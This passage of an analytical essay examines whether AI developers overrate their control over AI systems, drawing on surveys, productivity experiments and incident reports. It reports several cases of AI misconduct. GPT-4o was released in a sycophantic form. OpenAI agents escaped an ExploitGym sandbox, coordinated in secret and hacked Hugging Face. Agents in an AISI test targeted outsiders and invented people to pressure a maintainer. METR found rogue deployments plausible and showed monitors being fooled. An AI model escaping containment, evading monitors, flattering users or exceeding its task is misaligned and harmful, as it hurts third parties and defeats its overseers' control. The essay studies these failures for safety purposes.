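Whether this test is fair depends on which reactors and accidents it includes. A single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so it makes sense to count three accidents in total instead of five melted cores. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of three or more independent accidents would still be only about 4%. But his team had studied American reactors, and Chernobyl's was a Soviet design with different weaknesses. American reactors had one such accident in about 3,700 reactor-years by 2011. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one was about 17%, so the American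 record does little to refute his estimate.

Leaving out Fukushima is harder to defend. Its reactors were of an American type, and the *Reactor Safety Study* had treated natural disasters as a minor source of risk. Accidents from a cause that a calculation omits or underrates should count against that calculation.

In 1978, before any of these accidents, a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities, though the panel couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. This criticism has held up better than either side's reading of the accident record. The panel was describing overprecision, which the engineers could have shown without overrating their control. They could have reasoned carefully about every failure on their list and still been too sure that the list was complete.

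### The certainty trough

The difference between NASA's managers and its engineers fits a pattern that the sociologist MacKenzie called the certainty trough (MacKenzie, 1998). Uncertainty about a technology is high among the people who produce knowledge about it and among those furthest from that work, and lower among people in between. MacKenzie described the pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how engineers and officials came to believe claims about the accuracy of nuclear missiles.

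People who produce knowledge about a technology, such as engineers who test guidance systems, are fairly uncertain about it because they know how many assumptions go into a result. People who are committed to the technology but rely on results they didn't produce are the most certain. Opponents of the technology and supporters of rival technologies, who are further from the work that produces the results, are very uncertain.

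According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on *Inventing Accuracy*, people used doubts about missile accuracy to argue for manned bombers, for canceling the MX missile and for larger warheads. These doubts could be justified, but people also had reasons to want them to be. An outsider's low opinion of a company's safeguards therefore isn't automatically more accurate than the company's high one.

The trough describes how confidence varies between groups, but it doesn't show which group is right. Managers in the middle might be confident because the technology really is good, while engineers worry about defects that turn out to be harmless. To judge, we need an outcome to compare their confidence with. We have one for the Shuttle but not for nuclear missiles, which have fortunately never been used in a war.

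Lahsen challenged the pattern in a 2005 study of scientists who build computer models of the global climate. She observed and interviewed these modelers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. She found it hard to separate producers of knowledge from users, because people at many sites contribute to a climate model, and a scientist may know one part in detail but have to trust others for the rest. She also found that modelers were sometimes less able than some users to identify the shortcomings of their own models.

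It is also hard to say who counts as a producer at an AI company. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is a producer of that training, but she relies on colleagues for the data, the monitoring software and the results of other safety tests. She could be realistic about her own work and too trusting of theirs. If so, employees could all be candid about their own parts and still overrate the safety of the whole system.

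### Does closeness breed confidence or doubt?

On one view, working closely with a system makes people trust it. They have put months into it, they remember the faults they fixed, and they see it succeed on most days. If so, the builders of a safeguard should overrate it more than equally qualified people who didn't build it. Rocketdyne's estimate and Lahsen's findings fit this view, though the Shuttle's record doesn't show that Rocketdyne was wrong.

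The rival view is that people who work closely on a technology see more of its faults. Builders know which tests they skipped and which parts they don't understand, while people further away see a summary that omits most of this. This view predicts that builders will be less confident than the managers who rely on their work. NASA's overall estimates and MacKenzie's account both fit that prediction.

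The two predictions can both be true, because they compare builders with different people. Builders may know more about the faults than their managers do and still be more attached to the system than an independent expert is. The four estimates for the Shuttle's engines fit this pattern, with managers the most confident, builders in between and the independent expert the least confident. If AI researchers are more worried than their executives, that would support the second prediction, but the researchers could still be too confident themselves.

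The kind of contact people have with a technology probably matters as well. A designer is trying to make an engine run, whereas an inspector is looking for cracks in its turbine blades. In Matute's 1996 experiment, only the people trying to produce an outcome developed the illusion of control. An AI engineer who spends her days making a filter work may therefore become more confident in it than the evidence justifies, even if a colleague who spends just as long trying to break it does not.

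## Surveys and tests of people who build or deploy AI

No published study seems to have measured the illusion of control in AI developers. A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers since June 2024 found a test of the illusion in language models, but none in the people who make them. This single search may have missed relevant studies, especially those in psychology journals.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tested language models for the illusion of control. Researchers told a model that an organization had hired it to supervise a business activity that succeeds half the time. They added, for example, that the model knew the activity well or was free to run it as it liked, then asked it to estimate the chance of success. They counted any answer above 50% as an illusion of control. But a supervisor who knows an activity well may do better than average,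 so a test of engineers would have to score answers differently.

A small study of a creative AI tool comes closer to measuring how much control AI professionals think they have. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), eight people, mostly AI professionals and technical staff, tried a tool that lets users correct its assumptions before it generates anything. Seven of them rated their overall control, averaging 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study had no comparison group, and the ratings could overstate, understate or roughly match how much people actually steered the tool.

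### Programmers' speed and the security of their code

The best-measured error comes from people who use AI to write software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. They worked on projects they already knew well. Domenic Denicola, for instance, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. Before each task, the programmer estimated how long it would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI for that task.

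The table converts the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning researchers | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

The confidence interval for the measured time runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so AI probably did slow these programmers down. Afterwards they still thought it had made them faster, even though each had done about 15 tasks, roughly half of them without AI. They misread this comparison, perhaps because every task was different and they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. A company that never turns off a safeguard can't compare results with and without it.

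The programmers misjudged the difference an action made, which is an error about contingency. But it is weak evidence of an illusion of control, because the economists and machine-learning researchers did none of the work and their forecasts were further off than the programmers' own. A shared expectation that AI speeds up programming would explain both groups' errors without anyone overrating their personal influence.

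METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The ten returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new programmers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR's figures went from a 19% slowdown in the first trial to an 18% speedup for the returning group, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for that group as essentially unchanged.

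METR considers the new data "only very weak evidence" for how much AI helps, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which the researchers had banned AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a 20% speedup under assumptions chosen to favor a large one.

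A programmer who believed throughout 2025 that AI saved her 20% of her time would have been badly wrong in the spring and roughly right by the winter, because the tools had improved. Measurements of this kind of error therefore go out of date, and METR's second experiment gives no new comparison between what programmers believed and how long they took.

People who correctly judge that AI speeds up their own work can still misjudge its total effect. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that analyzes how engineering teams work. By May 2026, individuals were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than that output. A programmer who feels faster may not notice the extra hours her colleagues spend checking her code. The review also mentions an internal Anthropic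 study in which staff reported large gains and merged more code changes per day. Those staff build AI systems, but a count of code changes measures volume, so it can't show whether they overrated the benefit.

An older experiment dealt with safety more directly. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant generally wrote less secure code, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant is many generations out of date, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of AI-written code now. It is still one of the few experiments that compare how secure programmers think their code is with how secure it actually is.

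Perry's team also found that people who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into their prompts wrote code with fewer security flaws. We would expect the opposite if involvement simply made people overconfident. Perhaps the people who kept rewording their prompts were reading the answers critically, more to find flaws than to get the code to run.

### What a little control does to users

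In *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues built a social media feed with settings that were supposed to change which posts appeared. The settings worked for some people and acted at random for others. People were more satisfied with a feed that had settings, whether or not the settings worked. They may simply have liked having a slider, so their satisfaction doesn't show that they believed they were influencing the feed. But users often blamed themselves when the feed disappointed them, even if the settings were random, and this is hard to explain unless they thought the settings did something.

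In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people make forecasts using either an imperfect statistical model or their own judgment. People were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. They also forecast better as a result, because the model was better than they were. If a team accepts an automated safety test only once it can adjust the pass mark, that could likewise be harmless or even useful, as long as the test is good.

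*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) surveyed users about system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. Of those surveyed, 78.9% wanted a say in these prompts, but only 8.3% wanted to edit them without limits. One participant said that editing "makes me trust it more". System prompts do change how a chatbot behaves, so this extra trust may be partly justified. To measure how much of it comes only from feeling in control, researchers would have to give some users a prompt box that does nothing, as Vaccaro's team did with its settings.

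In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), participants flew simulated aircraft alongside an AI teammate. Some steered the teammate constantly and others never sent it a command, but the amount of steering made no significant difference to the team's score. Seven people micromanaged the teammate so much that they neglected their own aircraft, and they often took heavy damage or failed the round. They may have overestimated what their commands achieved, but distrust of the teammate could also explain their behavior.

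People with experience in AI did slightly worse on a quiz about how the teammate worked, although the researchers had expected them to do better. They may have assumed the teammate resembled systems they already knew. The trend was weak, but it doesn't support the idea that AI expertise protects people from misjudging an AI system.

People can also overestimate how well a model's choices match their own preferences without believing that they caused the match. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, paid people to make economic choices about risk, patience, fairness and strategy, and to predict what a generative AI would choose on a user's behalf. On every problem, the average prediction was closer to the human choices than to the AI's. Individuals also tended to predict that the AI would choose as they had. A developer who made this mistake would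 be too confident that a model behaves as intended, even if she had an accurate view of what training can do.

Explanations may add to the problem. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who read explanations of an AI system's behavior felt they understood it but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. A developer who reads a model's fluent account of its own reasoning could make the same error. None of these experiments on users tested that possibility, and most participants had little at stake.

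### Why optimism is not overconfidence

Several surveys have compared people who work on AI with the general public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) describes a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, published in 2025, of more than 1,000 people who had written AI papers and more than 5,000 other adults in the United States. Loakman and Lin ran their own survey of 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025. Anthropic polled its staff and US adults in August 2026 for *The AI expectations gap*.

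| View | Survey | People who work on AI | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me personally | Pew | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a good effect on how people do their jobs | Pew | 73% | 23% |
| AI is very likely to make people more productive | Pew | 74% | 17% |
| AI's effect on society is negative now | Loakman and Lin | 46% | 83% |
| AI's effect on society will be negative | Loakman and Lin | 51% | 77% |
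| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | Anthropic | 91% | 39% |

People who work on AI are clearly more optimistic, but the gap doesn't show that they are overconfident, because the other group could be too pessimistic. In the first row, both groups could be right, since AI researchers are in demand and well paid, and many other people have reason to worry about their jobs.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how sure people are. If every employee thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was 60% likely, all of them might say they expected one. If none came, that wouldn't show they had been overconfident.

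The Anthropic poll shows that treating the public as the standard can be misleading. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that, three months later, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a discovery of that rank makes the staff's optimism look better founded than the public's doubt. Being right about what AI can do doesn't make the staff right about whether they can control it. If anything, a company that expects rapid progress should expect its safeguards to face harder tests.

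About half of the practitioners in Loakman and Lin's survey thought AI was bad for society or would be. But the survey went out through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, and most of the practitioners who replied were academics. Their views may differ a lot from those of engineers at leading AI companies.

Researchers' answers about catastrophe are also inconsistent. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. When the question mentioned humanity losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%, even though a catastrophe caused by loss of control can't be more likely than AI catastrophe of any kind. Mentioning loss of control made the danger seem larger, much as question wording shifted the answers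 of Friedman's security officials. Neither figure reliably measures how much control researchers think anyone has.

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorts the concerns that nearly 4,000 AI researchers described. Malicious use came up most often, at 10.6%. Most researchers wrote about everyday harms and said little about extinction. People usually name the problem on their mind, so researchers who didn't mention loss of control don't necessarily consider it unlikely.

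*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew the least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the risks may make experts more worried, in which case some of those who know less are complacent. But people who are already worried may equally go on to study safety. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations, and because the true risk is unknown, it can't show which experts are wrong.

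### Employees who doubt their companies' control

Many staff at the leading AI companies don't feel secure about their models, although we might expect them to if building AI systems made people overrate their control. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the companies can solve this, while others think they should stop training new models. One researcher predicted that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

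The two dozen sources are close to the models and say plainly that they lack control, which is evidence against a general illusion among developers. But they are a small fraction of the staff, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a reporter, so their accounts don't establish how common their view is. Worried people can also be overconfident. An engineer who thinks a safeguard has a 10% chance of failing is overconfident if the chance is really 30%.

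Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. That fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which people who rely on others' results are more certain of them than the people who produce them. But employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which an executive could do even while estimating the risk as the researchers do. Executives' public statements also suggest concern about the risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has praised a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for slowing the pace. These statements may differ from what executives believe when they approve a release.

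In the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", a larger group of employees urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). A copy of the signatory list saved on the day of publication by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

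*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers of an open letter asked for the ability to slow AI development if it becomes necessary. They evidently think the world lacks good control over the pace of development, but someone could hold that view and still overrate a filter she works on. Signing was also a fairly low-risk way to express concern, because both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even so, nearly a quarter of the first signers withheld their names.

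The timing suggests that feedback influenced some of this concern. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it made OpenAI pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But worries inside the labs predate the breach. In *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, Perrigo (2024) described a report commissioned by the US government, whose co-author said the concern among lab employees was hard to overstate.

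### Silence in meetings

Managers can become overconfident even without an illusion of control if the people who know about a problem don't mention it. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet about a problem they knew of, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

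The survey question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy that felt professionally risky to raise, so it was broader than the headline. Someone who didn't mention that a chatbot often gets dates wrong would count toward the 82%, so the share who have kept quiet about a danger could be much lower.

The sample matters even more. "AI workers" can mean anyone from a researcher at a leading lab to a salesperson at a small start-up, and people who have kept quiet about a problem may be especially keen to answer an anonymous survey on the subject. If they were four times as likely to respond as everyone else, a true rate of 53% would produce a result of 82%. Without a known number of respondents and a sound recruitment method, the survey is evidence that some AI workers keep quiet, but it can't establish how many do so at the companies that build the most powerful models.

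In a survey by Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, 28% of employees said they had seen AI tools at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behavior inside the company, according to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*. Managers may therefore not hear about some problems and wrongly conclude that their safeguards are working.

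A better-targeted survey is under way for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, developed it with Coventry University. Its questions cover what stops people from raising concerns and how their companies handle those concerns. It also includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer, to screen out impostors without asking for names. Participation is voluntary, so people with grievances may still be more likely to respond.

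### Who joins and who leaves

A lab's staff can become more confident on average even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees doubt its safeguards. Each year 30% of the doubters leave, compared with 10% of the others, and the lab hires nobody. After three years, 69 doubters and 583 others remain, so the share of doubters has fallen from 20% to about 10.5%. Surveys would show growing confidence in the safeguards even if the safeguards had not improved.

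Some people do leave over safety. Fortune reported in September 2026 that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and declined to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which put about $2 million of his equity at risk. That was 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. According to The Information, OpenAI required departing employees to sign such agreements to keep equity they had already earned, but has since dropped the policy.

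These cases don't show that doubters leave at a higher rate than other people, because most departures never reach the news. Financial ties could also keep doubters from leaving. A rule that makes leaving expensive might have left OpenAI with more employees who were worried but said less about it. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners who think AI is bad for society may also stay in the field to steer it in a better direction.

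Employees' confidence in their lab's safety may also come from how they chose where to work. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, claims that dozens of people there work on making models more capable because they think it is good for Anthropic to be at the frontier, and that they would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This is one critic's impression, but the general pattern is plausible. If people join whichever lab they consider the most responsible, each lab will fill with employees who believe theirs is the safest, and most of them will be wrong. This overplacement would exist before they had built anything.

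Like the people in Klusowski's experiments who already had a favorite box, engineers at a company may already believe in a new safeguard when they volunteer to build it, while skeptics choose other projects. A lab could check for this by asking all its engineers how well they expect a safeguard to work before it assigns anyone to the project, then asking them all again some months later.

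## AI labs' safety judgments compared with what happened

A survey can show how confident a lab's staff are, but not whether their confidence is justified. Incidents are more useful for judging that, because a lab sometimes publishes afterward what it had decided before the incident and on what evidence. OpenAI has done this for a model release and a hacking test, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has done the same for one of its own tests.

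### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Staff recognized the fault by Sunday and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version.

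OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no test for it in its release process. It released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

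The user trial was weak evidence, and OpenAI could have seen why beforehand. Flattery pleases people, at least at first, so users would probably have liked the update whether it was good or sycophantic. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavior problem, and that 80% of user trials go well whether or not it does. A good trial then leaves the chance of a problem at 10%. Suppose also that testers express unease about half of the bad updates and a tenth of the good ones. Their unease raises the chance of a problem to

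(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 36%

These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a vague doubt can be more informative than a precise measurement that would have come out the same whether or not there was a problem. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training this update, and believes this helped weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It then treated users' approval as evidence that the training had worked, even though it had trained the model partly to win that approval.

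An illusion of control could have contributed to the decision to launch. OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and it expected a "fairly subtle update". It had released five major updates to the model in under a year, which could have made its trainers too confident that the next one would turn out as they intended. But OpenAI doesn't report what its trainers believed about their own influence. Nobody had measured sycophancy before the launch, and that missing information explains the decision without any such belief.

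Commercial incentive is another plausible explanation, since OpenAI benefits when people enjoy using ChatGPT, though its account doesn't discuss revenue. There is less evidence of time pressure. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing test and the testers' doubts as signs that OpenAI released the update prematurely, but OpenAI mentions no deadline. Bad luck explains little, because rewarding a model for winning approval predictably encourages flattery.

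Georgetown Law also collected explanations from OpenAI's staff. One model designer mentioned a system message with unintended effects, while the head of model behavior said the company hadn't used user feedback with enough nuance. Both explanations could be right, but if the people who worked on the model emphasized different causes afterwards, they probably couldn't have predicted the combined effect of their changes with much confidence.

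### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents while running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety group Redwood Research.

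OpenAI had judged that the sandbox was isolated enough and that its monitoring was adequate for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. It had switched off its product filters to measure the most the models could do. It also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but didn't run them on these tests. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says it had concentrated this monitoring on staff's use of coding agents and had based its network controls on its understanding of the threat at the time.

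That understanding could have changed before the attack, because staff saw several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run with an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
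| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that an internal service had an intruder with administrator powers | They repaired and rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led to OpenAI's own agents | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

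The agents were back on the internet by July 8, about a day after the tests resumed, and broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. OpenAI did not find out for about a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Of all these decisions, restarting the tests looks most like an illusion of control. Staff found a fault, fixed it, and apparently believed the fix was enough to contain the agents. Such confidence in a fix is usually reasonable with ordinary software, but here it was wrong because the agents soon found other flaws.

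But missing information could also explain the decision. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. They seem to have treated the problem as a broken service with a security hole. An outsider with the same limited information and no part in the repair might also have restarted the tests.

Other people at the company had the information its leaders lacked. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and responders had traced an alert to it on June 27. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone kept quiet out of fear, as some AI workers say in surveys that they do, but the effect on the decision was similar to that of such silence.

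The error is also harder to correct in this case than in the laboratory experiments, where a student who presses a button always sees whether the light comes on. At OpenAI, agents had been getting onto the internet since May 26, but the leaders who later handled the response didn't know this, so they would have counted most of the weeks after that date as free of breaches. An undetected breach is wrongly counted in the four-cell table as a week when the safeguard was on and nothing happened, so even someone who compared all four cells correctly would overrate the safeguard.

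Commercial incentive explains less here than it did for ChatGPT, because the model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. Staff might still have wanted their test results quickly, but OpenAI gives no reason for resuming on July 7, so we can't tell how much time pressure mattered.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of events. Bad luck played some part, since the agents used previously unknown flaws, but it doesn't explain the pattern, because agents had also reached the internet in May and June by more than one route. One contributing cause was also partly visible beforehand. OpenAI had results before the attack showing that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, though it may have had no obvious reason to see unsolved tasks as a danger. Those 198 accounted for 93%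 of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

#### OpenAI's judgments since the attack

OpenAI now says that its current monitors, had they been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This judgment may be too optimistic. Before searching its old records, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behavior seen in the attack. If the deployed monitors include those improvements, their success on this case is weaker evidence that they would catch the next incident, which OpenAI acknowledges may look different.

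Another of its findings is better evidence because it compares what happens with and without a safeguard, a comparison needed to judge control. OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, then ran it with and without the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products. Adding them could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold, though the experiments are preliminary.

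Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its account of what it believed about the sandbox. METR's team spent six days at the company and studied the agents' behavior from July 7 to 13. It did not examine the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR took no payment. It said it worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

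OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly on how far the company was at fault. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter post for general readers that they "should have". OpenAI concedes only in the post that its staff made a mistake given what they knew.

### A test with the internet left on

Professional model testers can also misjudge a set-up. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates models from several companies, tested seven models on a hacking challenge in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, in 10 of those runs, in which agents went beyond the task and targeted real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.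 The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given these agents open internet access, so they did not escape. The access was meant to let them download tools and to make the test realistic. AISI had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Both were common practice. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. General security monitoring picked up strange traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

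This error fits the statistical account of expectations better than it fits an illusion of control. Experience with weaker models gave AISI a prior that no longer suited the new ones. AISI had also left the connection open, so it had no barrier of its own to overrate. It relied partly on other people's control, because it had thought that models with alignment training might not need an explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone.

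AISI is a government body and doesn't sell AI models, so pressure to release a product can't explain its mistake. This matters for the other cases because a serious misjudgment of this kind can happen without a commercial motive. AISI did have some reason to prefer open access, because it made the results more realistic and therefore more useful.

AISI had little time to learn from OpenAI, which disclosed its own incident only four days before the behavior at AISI began. It is harder to assess whether AISI was unlucky. One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The runs weren't independent, which weakens that rate as evidence against bad luck. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

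Anthropic has reported four incidents with a simpler cause, a configuration error. In hacking tests built by an outside partner, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the error had connected it to the internet. Whoever set up the tests was wrong about the isolation, but a person can make that mistake without generally overestimating their control.

### Outside reviews of labs' assessments

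Incidents are a biased sample of labs' safety judgments because they include only the ones that went wrong. Outside reviews are a useful complement because a reviewer can examine a judgment before anyone knows how it will turn out. The few reviews so far mostly support the labs' conclusions but find fault with their arguments.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It was less convinced by Anthropic's tests of the model's intentions. The tests had missed some minor misbehavior, and the model might have recognized that it was being tested, so METR suspected that other misbehavior had gone undetected. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without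 a major incident.

A few weeks without a major incident are much better evidence against frequent problems than against rare ones. If the chance of a major incident were 20% a week, five weeks would pass without one only 33% of the time. If it were 1% a week, they would do so 95% of the time, even though the chance of an incident within a year would be about 41%. METR also had other evidence, and the lack of dramatic new abilities in a model with so many users is some evidence of what it can do.

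Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, partly on the basis of a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) judged the evidence "inadequate". The survey had too few people and too coarse a choice of answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR eventually agreed with Anthropic because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

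If METR is right, Anthropic reached a correct conclusion with more confidence than its evidence allowed, which is overprecision without overestimation. Because the risk was very low, no incident would reveal the excess confidence, and anyone judging by outcomes would count the judgment as a success. But a company that argues this way will eventually reach a wrong conclusion with the same confidence.

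A reviewer's agreement with a lab also doesn't show that the lab's judgment was correct, since METR and Anthropic could both be wrong, like the participants and observers who shared one record in the yoked experiments. METR avoids some of this problem by running its own tests, but much of what it knows about a lab's safeguards still comes from the lab.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report looked at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes its conclusion that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The Frontier Risk Report also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments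 to become much more plausible "in the coming months".

For the same report, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught this almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time to beat. The exercise let Anthropic judge its monitors by a test result rather than an impression.

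The attack on Hugging Face came about two months after the report and is a rough check on METR's judgment. It supports METR's warning, since hundreds of agents pursued a shared project for days without OpenAI's knowledge. It is also consistent with METR's reassuring conclusion, because OpenAI stopped the tests soon after it began investigating the July 19 alert. But OpenAI had investigated on June 27 and July 5 without grasping the scale of the problem, so METR's conclusions may depend on a company knowing what to investigate. They also concerned the models that existed when METR did its research, and OpenAI's later prototype may have been more capable.

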